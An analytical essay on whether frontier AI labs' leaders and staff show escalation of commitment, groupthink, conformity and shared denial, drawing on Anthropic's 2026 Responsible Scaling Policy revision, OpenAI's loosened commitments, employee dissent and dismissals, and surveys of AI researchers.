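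On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a third version. Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update so far in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it would no longer keep its commitment to pause scaling or delay releasing new models when they outpaced its safety measures. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the new policy, quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Anthropic can still pause, but the decision now depends on its leaders' judgement.

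### Was there bad news?

There was, and Anthropic (2026) reported it when announcing the new version, setting out what it had hoped the original policy would achieve and how far the policy had succeeded. Some of the results were good. The policy had made the company build better safeguards, including filters that block questions about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require companies to publish their own.

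Anthropic had expected that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, it often could not tell whether a model had reached that level. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Governments had also moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

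This news weakens the argument that building frontier models lets a careful company use what it learns to persuade everybody else. But it also strengthens the case for continuing, because stopping alone achieves less if nobody else is going to stop. If governments had acted quickly, Anthropic would presumably have continued under the new rules. It may still be correct to continue whether the news is good or bad, but a company with that strategy will rarely have to ask whether the strategy has failed.

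The commercial news was excellent, and Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion by November. In the replication of Staw's experiment, people invested most in their own choices when those were doing well. A company whose revenue is growing quickly has an ordinary business reason to keep building its product. Escalation better explains the beliefs of people who joined to prevent a catastrophe and have to decide whether the commercial success is helping to prevent it.

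### Have newcomers judged it differently?

Nobody can repeat the bank study at Anthropic, because the people who chose its strategy have never handed control of it to anyone else. The founders still jointly control most shareholder votes. Given the same evidence, a new chief executive might cancel the next model or continue as before.

New employees are a poor substitute for new leaders, because they chose to work for a company that was already following the strategy. They could support it as strongly as the founders do because people who already agreed with it were more likely to join. If they support it less, as Amodei fears, they may care less about safety.

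Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment is slightly better evidence. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was written by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, so at least one person with influence was willing to give up a prominent part of the company's approach. If the original policy counts as the strategy, Anthropic did the opposite of escalating, because it dropped a part that it found was not working. The charge of escalation makes sense only if the strategy is to stay at the frontier, since Anthropic kept that strategy and dropped the rule that might have interrupted it.

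### Did the criteria for stopping move?

Anthropic does worst on this test. Its 2023 policy made further training conditional on the company having safeguards ready. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of the strictest requirements are now only recommendations. Anthropic publishes its plans for improving safety in a roadmap whose goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

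Anthropic's main defence is that the old requirements might have been impossible to meet. It cites the research institute RAND, which reported that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy. It rejected this because it would have gone against the policy's intended spirit, and instead changed the rule openly before its models reached those levels.

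Anthropic gave up its hard commitments openly, which counts in its favour. The blogger thezvi criticizes the decision in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but thinks that breaking the commitments officially now shows more integrity than breaking them silently later. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that the policy always allowed for revision and specifically mentioned the possibility that other developers would not adopt similar commitments. Yet it accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. A commenter on that post who had questioned employees about this reports that, on more than a dozen occasions, they said the commitments were binding.

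If those employees meant what they said, they were mistaken about how firmly their employer was committed. That mistake matters more to someone like Ruth than the wording of the policy. If she joined because of the rule, she has to decide again whether to work there when the company drops it, but by then she has colleagues, shares and two years of effort to lose.

A rule that leaders can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient does not protect them well against escalation. In the earlier example, paying for a trial was worthwhile only because the company would stop if the trial failed. Anthropic has replaced its rule partly with reports on the risks of its models, which it will publish every three to six months. In certain circumstances, outside experts without major conflicts of interest will review unredacted or lightly redacted versions. These reviewers could tell the public that the company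 should stop, but the people who chose to continue would still make the decision.

### Would an uninvolved judge go on?

Someone with no stake in Anthropic would have to estimate how much of its work competitors would replace if it stopped. The strongest evidence that they would replace most of it is that several companies build similar models and customers can switch between them quickly. But Anthropic also influences the race, because releasing a better model than its rivals' gives them a reason to hurry. Its founders held Claude back in 2022 because they worried about this.

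A reasonable person could therefore approve of staying near the frontier and still object to pushing it forward. The argument from safety research justifies access to very capable models, but it does not obviously justify having the best one. Anthropic could reply that a company in third place will lose its best researchers and much of its influence over policy. That may be true, but it is a separate argument, and it sets no limit on how far ahead a company should try to get, since a lead can always be larger.

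The judge might also doubt that Anthropic drifted into this position after setbacks. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic document for investors that described plans for a model ten times more capable than any then available. In it, the company also predicted that those with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. If Anthropic's leaders already intended to compete for the lead, the 2024 release was part of that plan, not a reaction to bad news. Critics could still accuse them of being less than clear about the plan, but that would be a criticism of their honesty rather than evidence that they persisted with a failing strategy.

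Some of Anthropic's decisions are hard to explain as escalation of commitment. By holding back Claude, it gave OpenAI time to release ChatGPT first, in November 2022, and gave up whatever it might have gained from being first. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to its latest model without being certain the model required them. But Anthropic held back Claude when it had no customers to disappoint and far less invested in commercial success, and the later safeguards did not slow its business much. Anthropic itself says the burden was reasonable. Neither decision shows what Anthropic would do if safety required giving up a lead worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

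The evidence suggests that escalation explains only part of Anthropic's decision to continue. Its argument about competition is a real reason to continue, and its leaders have described their failures more frankly than people usually do when defending a bad decision. But they removed the rule that would have tested their willingness to stop, and they are the ones judging how strong the argument about competition is, so even someone who thinks they are sincere has reason to want a second opinion.

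### OpenAI's version of the same change

OpenAI has loosened its commitments too. Its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help. The promise has never come into effect, and OpenAI would decide which projects qualify. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

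OpenAI has not had a change of management like those at the banks either. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days, before anyone could review the company's strategy. Anthropic's founders had less reason than Altman to defend OpenAI's past decisions after they left, so their choice to keep building larger models is some evidence that they believed in the approach and were not just trying to justify it.

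The two companies loosened their rules within a year of each other, which also makes the psychology of either one's leaders a less complete explanation. Both faced the same competitors and lack of regulation, which would push even a new chief executive towards weaker commitments. Self-justification could still affect how readily each company's leaders accepted that they had no alternative.

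## Do close-knit groups stop hearing doubts?

Groups decided to loosen those safety commitments, and a group can approve something that several of its members privately think is a mistake. Suppose Ruth is one of eight people at a meeting about releasing a new model. She thinks the testing was too short, but nobody else objects, so she keeps quiet. The other seven may have kept quiet for the same reason, or they may have persuaded one another over months of working together that the testing was fine. People tend to call both cases groupthink, but only in the second did people's beliefs change.

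### Janis's theory of groupthink

Irving Janis developed his theory of groupthink in the early 1970s by studying American foreign-policy disasters. One was the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, a failed attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy had approved it after consulting some of the ablest people in his government. In *Groupthink*, an early version of the theory, Janis argues that members of a friendly and loyal group stop thinking critically about its plans because they have adopted its norms as their own, not because they fear punishment. He says they tend to believe that whatever the leader or the majority proposes is sound.

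*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the full model as a chain of causes. The group must be at least moderately cohesive. Groupthink is more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred option, it has no methodical way of making decisions, and its members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also contributes, especially when members see little hope of finding a better option than the leader's. Under these conditions people seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms. The table gives an example of each from Janis's draft.

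| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel joked about his staff having lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers |
| Rationalization | President Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to peace talks; if it didn't, they said, another four weeks would |
| Belief in the group's morality | Kennedy let a senator explain his misgivings about the invasion, then went on to the next item without asking for reactions |
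| Stereotypes of opponents | Kennedy's advisers assumed that Castro's forces were too weak to resist |
| Pressure on dissenters | Johnson greeted a doubter at a meeting with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" |
| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger objected strongly to the invasion in a memo but hardly spoke against it in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and two of his senior ministers had different assumptions about the plan, but the meetings proceeded as if everyone agreed |
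| "Mindguards" who keep bad news from the group | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop objecting because the president had made up his mind |

According to the model, such a group considers too few options and goals, and does not reconsider the options it has chosen or rejected. It looks for too little information, favours whatever supports its choice, and makes no plans for what might go wrong.

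An AI lab seems to fit this description well, because its staff keep secrets from outsiders, many of them had similar beliefs before they joined, and they are racing against competitors. But the groupthink model has so many parts that almost any organization, including ones that make good decisions, will match some of them.

One of Janis's observations is useful even if the rest of his theory is wrong. He cites the historian James Thomson, who worked in Johnson's White House, on how the president's advisers "domesticated" doubters. They made a doubter feel welcome as long as he didn't tell outsiders or challenge the assumptions behind the group's earlier decisions. A lab could treat Ruth the same way, welcoming her criticism of its tests as long as she never tells a journalist or asks whether the lab should train the next model at all. Her managers would hear doubts every day and might sincerely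 think they encouraged dissent.

### How the theory has fared

Janis mostly chose cases that had ended badly, and people who write about a fiasco tend to look for faults in how it happened. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews attempts to test the theory more fairly. In the most ambitious one, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) used historians' accounts to compare ten decisions with a profile of groupthink. They agreed with Janis about the seven decisions he studied in detail, but only one of the three others he suspected fitted the profile. They then tested which conditions led groups to seek agreement. Faults in how a group was organized and made decisions had a strong effect, but cohesion and stress did not.

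Experiments have also given little support to the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies, most using small groups of students. In one, by Carrie Leana, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though cohesion based on liking may have done some harm in larger groups. Friends may find it easier than strangers to tell each other that a plan is bad. Janis knew of evidence that people who feel accepted conform less outwardly, but he thought they censored their own thoughts instead.

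The evidence about leaders is better. In several experiments, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution discussed fewer options or facts. Leana found that these groups tended to adopt the leader's solution, though their members privately agreed with it less. If labs work the same way, Ruth's doubts are more likely to go unheard because a manager announces the release date at the start of the meeting than because she likes her colleagues.

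Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, tested the whole model at once by videotaping 64 groups of four people and measuring all 24 of its variables. Park found support for only two of the model's 23 predictions. Even if all 23 were false, about one would be expected to pass the usual significance test by chance. The groups met only for the study, so they lacked the shared history of Kennedy's advisers or a lab's founders. But the theory did so badly in its fullest test that it is a poor basis for conclusions about AI labs.

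Case studies do not make up for this. In 1989 Esser and a colleague went through the official report on the Challenger space shuttle explosion and found twice as many statements that fitted groupthink as contradicted it. The proportion that fitted rose during the last day before the launch. Aldag and Fuller object that people converge on an option as any decision approaches. The 1989 study also had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the discussions before a successful launch would have looked any different.

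People in some of Janis's cases may not have changed their minds. Clark McCauley re-examined the cases in 1989 and concluded that the advisers on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam had gone along in public without agreeing in private. Schlesinger, the best-known example of a groupthink victim, knew all along that he was against the Bay of Pigs invasion. In four other decisions, McCauley thought that people had come to believe in the plan.

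### Going along with the majority

There is much stronger evidence that people repeat what those around them say. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Before they answered, several of his assistants, posing as participants, gave the same wrong answer aloud. People repeated it about a third of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern, each in a room with five assistants. Participants gave wrong answers 33 percent of the time when the assistants did, and almost never when the assistants were right. Paying participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced the error rate to 25 percent.

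Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions. When the assistants said that trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of participants agreed, compared with 29 percent when the assistants said they should not. The difference averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. These students may have thought very little about trade unions, though, while Ruth has spent years thinking about AI. The students also answered aloud and nobody asked them again in private, so the experiment does not show whether they had changed their minds.

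Two other findings suggest how the results might differ at a lab. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a Bosnian experiment in which people conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group, as Ruth's colleagues belong to hers. But people seem to conform less when they are judging harm to others. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, participants judged people's behaviour in private and then again after hearing others disagree. They switched to the others' view 52 percent of the time on questions of fairness and 32 percent on questions of care.

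Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, argues that textbooks make people seem weaker than they are, since about 68 percent of the answers in Asch's trials were independent. If Ruth and her seven colleagues all had the same doubt, and each had a separate one in three chance of staying silent, nobody would speak in only one of 6,561 meetings. But the chances are not separate, because each person who says nothing makes it harder for the next one to object. Each person who speaks up also makes it easier. Asch reported in 1955 that participants made only about a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room gave the right answer. Ruth might therefore do more good by speaking first than by making the best argument.

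### What discussion does to opinions

Talking to like-minded people can push everyone further in the direction they already leaned, an effect psychologists call group polarization. In a 2007 study, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups from two Colorado cities discuss climate change and other political questions. People from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and people from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Differences within the groups also shrank. Participants gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion, so they were probably not just being polite.

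This complicates the earlier example, in which Ruth's estimate of the risk moved to her colleagues' average. After discussing the risk, colleagues who all start at 10 percent might end up at 5, and a worried safety team that starts at 30 percent might end up at 40. Someone on either team would hear many new arguments, but mostly for the side the team already favored.

Groups also tend to talk about what everybody already knows. Suppose three people are reviewing a model. All of them know the same two reasons to release it, and each also knows a different reason to wait, so all three favour release when the meeting starts. Together they know three reasons to wait, but they will discover this only if each mentions the reason the others don't know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of students a similar problem, choosing the best of three candidates for student president.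 When every member had all the information, more than four-fifths of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that nobody could see at first who was best, fewer than a quarter did.

A lab creates this problem when it keeps research secret between teams, which it does for good security reasons. The group can then make a bad decision without anyone suppressing a doubt, because Ruth may not know that there are already two other pieces of bad news besides hers.

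### Thinking that everyone else agrees

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group doubt something but each thinks the others accept it. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller described an example at Princeton University, where students on average felt less comfortable with the campus's drinking habits than they thought other students did. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly thought was normal, but the women's did not.

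Hiding doubts can also change what people believe. If everyone at Ruth's lab hides the same doubt, each of them will see experts who seem confident and may reasonably take that confidence as evidence. Some will then lose their doubts, persuaded by colleagues who were only pretending to agree.

Pluralistic ignorance can end within hours, unlike a real consensus. Ruth's manager could ask the eight people at the meeting to write down anonymously their estimate of the chance that the testing missed something serious, and then read out the answers. If most of them were worried, they would find out immediately.

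### Sincere and appointed dissenters

One commonly suggested remedy for groupthink is a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group's plan. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with sincere dissent in experiments published in 2001. Groups with a member who really disagreed came up with more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

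One likely explanation is that people respond differently to someone who is taking a risk. If Ruth objects because she is worried, her colleagues have to consider that a person they respect has looked at the same evidence and thinks they are wrong. They can praise her argument and go ahead as planned if she is objecting only because it is her turn. To replace the doubters it loses, a lab therefore has to hire people who disagree and make it safe for them to say so, rather than assign the doubters' arguments to someone else.

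### When denial is contagious

People can also share a delusion without any pressure to conform. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, gives a mathematical model in which each person decides privately whether to face bad news. People in the model enjoy hope and suffer from dread, as in Akerlof and Dickens's model of dangerous jobs. Bénabou adds that one person's denial changes how bad the truth is for everyone else.

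Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Ruth and a colleague, Ben, are working on a risky strategy, and each can carry on or stop. The rules are:

- If the strategy is sound, each person who carries on makes both of them 4 points better off.
- Carrying on costs the person who does it 1 point of effort.
- Hope and dread are worth half of what a person expects to gain or lose. Someone who expects to gain 8 points enjoys 4 points of hope.

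The two people then learn that the strategy is dangerous. Each person who carries on will make both of them 4 points worse off. Someone who accepts the news stops, while someone who denies it carries on, thinks the other will too, and looks forward to gaining 8 points.

Suppose Ben faces the news. If Ruth faces it too, they both stop and she gets 0. If she denies it, she loses 1 point to effort and 4 to the harm she does herself, and gains 4 from hope. That totals −1, so she does better to face the news.

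Now suppose Ben denies the news and carries on. If Ruth faces it, she suffers 4 points of harm from his work and 2 points of dread, for a total of −6. If she joins him in denial, she loses 1 point to effort and suffers 8 points of harm, but gains 4 points from hope, for a total of −5. Ben's denial has made the truth so unpleasant for Ruth that she now does better to deny it too.

The result reverses if the news is only disappointing. Suppose each person who carries on still makes both of them 2 points better off, but the work takes 3.5 points of effort and keeping the news out of mind takes another 2. The table shows Ruth's total in each case.

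| | Ben faces the news | Ben denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous strategy: Ruth faces the news | 0 | −6 |
| Dangerous strategy: Ruth denies it | −1 | −5 |
| Disappointing strategy: Ruth faces the news | 0 | 3 |
| Disappointing strategy: Ruth denies it | 0.5 | 2.5 |

When the strategy is merely disappointing, Ben's denial benefits Ruth because he keeps doing useful work. That makes the truth easier for her to bear, so she does better to face it. If they both denied the news, they would get 2.5 each, compared with 0 if they both faced it. Bénabou calls this group morale, as in a losing sports team that keeps trying. With the dangerous strategy, they get −5 each if they both deny the news, and neither can do better by facing it alone.

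Denial also spreads more easily from managers to staff than the reverse, because managers' mistakes usually harm staff more than staff's mistakes harm managers. Bénabou expects denial to be most common where people have few ways out, for example because their savings are in the company's shares. Nobody could escape an AI catastrophe, so under the model, people outside the labs may also prefer not to think about what the labs are doing.

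Very bad news can have the opposite effect. If each person who carried on with the dangerous strategy did 7 points of harm to both of them instead of 4, Ruth would get −10.5 by facing the news and −11 by joining Ben in denial. She would face it whatever he did. Bénabou shows that worse news can end a shared delusion or start one, depending on how closely people's fates are tied. This makes the model hard to test on a real lab, because nobody knows which numbers apply.

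Bénabou acknowledges that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of denial across a whole firm or market, but he cites evidence that insiders can believe their own industry's optimism. Before the 2008 financial crisis, managers who worked on mortgage securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house near the peak of the market, and slower to sell when prices fell. They would hardly have taken that risk with their own homes if they had privately known that a crash was coming.

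### Open dissent at the labs

In 2026, staff at AI labs were still voicing doubts and hearing them from colleagues. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Any worried employee could see from the letter that at least a thousand others were worried too, which would make pluralistic ignorance on that question hard to sustain.

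*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an October report for Axios, describes researchers who openly criticise their employers and sometimes get their way. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI says what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policies, and people close to the companies say executives were also responding to public hostility to AI. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

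In November, Mills's Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

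These reports are strong evidence against the idea that labs make everybody complacent. They are weaker evidence that the labs listen to unwelcome opinions, because the leaders share some of the worries. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and quoted an essay by Amodei. An employee who says the same is agreeing with Amodei, her chief executive. In Bénabou's model, staff tend to accept bad news when their leader does, so their realism does not show what they would do if he began to deny it.

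Doubts about the leaders are a better test. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. These employees clearly had not adopted all of their leaders' views. But Mills does not name them, and they might not have said the same at a company meeting. The reports also do not show how many of their colleagues agree. The people who sign letters and talk to journalists are probably the most worried, and the 1,100 who signed are a small part of the industry's staff.

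### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Curi, the company said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or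 speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company with dangerous technology needs to be able to fire people who leak information about it, and it may be unable to explain publicly what they did without revealing more. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the firings suggest a rule like the one Thomson saw in Johnson's White House, where people could express doubts as long as they kept them from outsiders.

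The effect on colleagues may not depend on who is right. If Ruth worked at OpenAI, she would know that three people who did work like hers had lost their jobs after a dispute about information. She might start checking with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's questions, or leaving the awkward ones to someone else. If many people did this, managers would hear fewer concerns and might conclude that staff had become more confident.

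Bénabou's model gives a reason for labs to protect dissenters before there is any bad news. People who don't yet know how a strategy will turn out would want a rule that made the truth hard to ignore, because shared denial of serious danger leaves them worse off on average. Once they are committed to the strategy and the news is bad, the same people may prefer not to hear it and may resent whoever brings it. The protection would therefore do little if managers could withdraw it at that point.

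### Clear-sighted staff at a reckless company

Even if nobody at a lab deceived themselves, the lab could take risks that its staff thought were wrong. Suppose delaying a model for a year would create a 20 percent chance of bankruptcy, while releasing it now would create a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Shareholders would lose everything in a bankruptcy or a catastrophe, so an executive who considered only the shareholders' money would release it now. Ruth and her colleagues could find other jobs after a bankruptcy, but a catastrophe would kill them, so they would all rather wait.

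The company might release the model anyway. Suppose 100 researchers are working on it and the release would have to stop if 40 refused to continue. If Ruth refuses alone, she loses her job and her unvested shares, someone slightly less skilled replaces her, and the release is a week late. She would refuse if she knew that 39 others would, but asking them might get her fired before she found out. All 100 may therefore finish a model that none of them wants to release.

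Hiring can make this more likely without changing anyone's beliefs. Interviewers who look for people who are easy to work with may end up with staff who see the danger clearly but dislike confrontation. A company can also have a small team study catastrophic risks and rarely talk to anyone else, so most staff never learn what it has found. Companies organize themselves in these ways for ordinary reasons, but doing so makes it easier to override the staff's objections, even if no manager intends that.

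Some staff will support the release because they think a less careful competitor would take their lab's place if it went bankrupt. But employees of several labs believe their own lab is the most careful, and they can't all be right.

Elite researchers are in a stronger position than the example suggests. Curi reports that the best are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this scarcity gives them enormous leverage. If ten such people refused to work on a model, the company could not easily replace them. A junior member of the safety team has much less power, but she may know the most about what is wrong with the model.

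Staff could solve part of the problem with a conditional pledge. Each researcher would promise to stop work on the model if at least 39 others did the same, and an independent organization would collect the pledges and keep the names secret. Nobody would have to act alone, and if only 12 people signed, their managers would never know who they were. If 70 signed, the company would learn that most of the people building its model had been waiting for one another to object.

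## What do current and former lab staff say, and which explanation does it fit?

No published survey has measured researchers' beliefs both before and after they joined a frontier AI lab. The direct evidence comes from surveys that compare people with different employers at a single point in time, and from public statements by current and former staff, many of them made in the autumn of 2026. This evidence can't show what Ruth would have believed if she had stayed at her nonprofit, but some of it fits certain explanations much better than others.

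### Surveys by employer

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* About three-quarters worked at universities or research organizations. About 3 percent of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, reports that this figure was consistent between academia and industry. But researchers at firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

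McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*.

People in industry trusted companies more than academics did, but were about as likely to put existential risk first. Working for a company would produce this pattern if it changed role beliefs more than risk beliefs. Selection would produce it too, because researchers who distrust companies have a good reason to stay at universities. Only about 125 people put existential risk first, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups. Also, most firms that employ AI researchers are not frontier labs.

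A smaller survey separated safety researchers from everyone else. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with a list of statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives some of the average answers.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
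| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Industry staff and academics gave similar answers, and neither group was consistently more worried. The survey included fewer than 20 people from industry, so differences this small could easily be chance. Safety researchers differed from both groups by much more, so the subject people worked on seems to have mattered more than their employer. But most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge, so the survey is weak evidence about safety teams inside labs.

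### Believers and sceptics

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at frontier labs, four who used to work at one, and nine academics. Those at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The four former lab researchers were divided.

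Everyone at a lab said they regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and one was impressed by how openly the leaders raised their own worries about it. One PhD student said that people at universities who brought the subject up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics assume anyone who isn't criticizing doesn't know enough.

These comments suggest that universities socialize people too. If academics learn to scoff at predictions of rapid progress, part of the gap between their views and those of lab staff comes from academia, and outside researchers are not the neutral baseline that critics of the labs often take them to be. Selection also contributes, since interviewees at labs said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the labs.

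Learning is also a good explanation, and a belief that spreads through social pressure can still be right. A former lab researcher said that people inside had watched progress continue as one argument against it after another proved false. Events since then have mostly supported those who expected progress to continue. A year after the interviews, OpenAI was briefing journalists on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

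The sample was small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 who took part through personal contacts and recommendations. But if working at a lab affected these researchers, it apparently made them take a dangerous scenario more seriously, the opposite of what critics usually expect.

### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he added that many executives and senior researchers phrase things to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private.

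Two people who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety research team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger's support made the warning far more explosive.

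Hubinger's estimate is high even among AI researchers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over our future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent, which is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Hubinger's figure is at least twice the median, although he was estimating a narrower outcome over a shorter period.

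Marks says the people who have given the most years to the work and own the most shares are the most concerned. That is hard to reconcile with simple denial, because if people at labs protected themselves by deciding that AI was safe, this group should be the calmest.

However, his remark doesn't show that the job makes people more worried. Suppose a lab's first 100 employees put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent when they joined, and the next 900 put it at 10 percent. If working there lowers everyone's estimate by a fifth, the senior staff will be at 24 percent and the junior staff at 8, so the senior staff will still be three times as worried even though the job has made everyone less worried. Marks was giving an impression, not reporting a survey, and a safety researcher probably talks most to the senior people who share his concerns.

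Some critics think the warnings are marketing, because a company whose product might end the world sounds valuable. If so, the statements would be weak evidence of what staff believe. But Coxon had given up his chance of owning Anthropic shares. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for solving alignment for superintelligence (making AI far more capable than people do what they intend) and is not clearly on track to get one, which a marketing department would probably have left out. Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in public than in private also counts against the marketing explanation.

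The statements are much more compatible with bias about the employer. Hubinger thinks Anthropic "is trying its best". According to Nolan, Marks says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, describes the same argument but rejects it. Coxon believes OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand them but think they have to win the race because no rival would be as careful. He thinks neither company is acting responsibly.

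All three think AI could kill everyone. Coxon disagrees with the people still building it about whether the danger is a reason to stop or to build it first. The answer depends heavily on how much worse the competitors are.

### Zarkesh's letter

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how that belief about competitors might become biased. Zarkesh reports joining Anthropic in October 2024, rising to lead a team that built tools for researchers, and quitting about three months before publishing the letter in November. One reason was a loss of confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

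Zarkesh starts by accepting that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic people. If such people think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to accept. But this argument works only if the rivals really are worse. If Anthropic thought better of OpenAI, it would find its own contribution to the race harder to defend, so it has an incentive to keep its opinion of OpenAI low.

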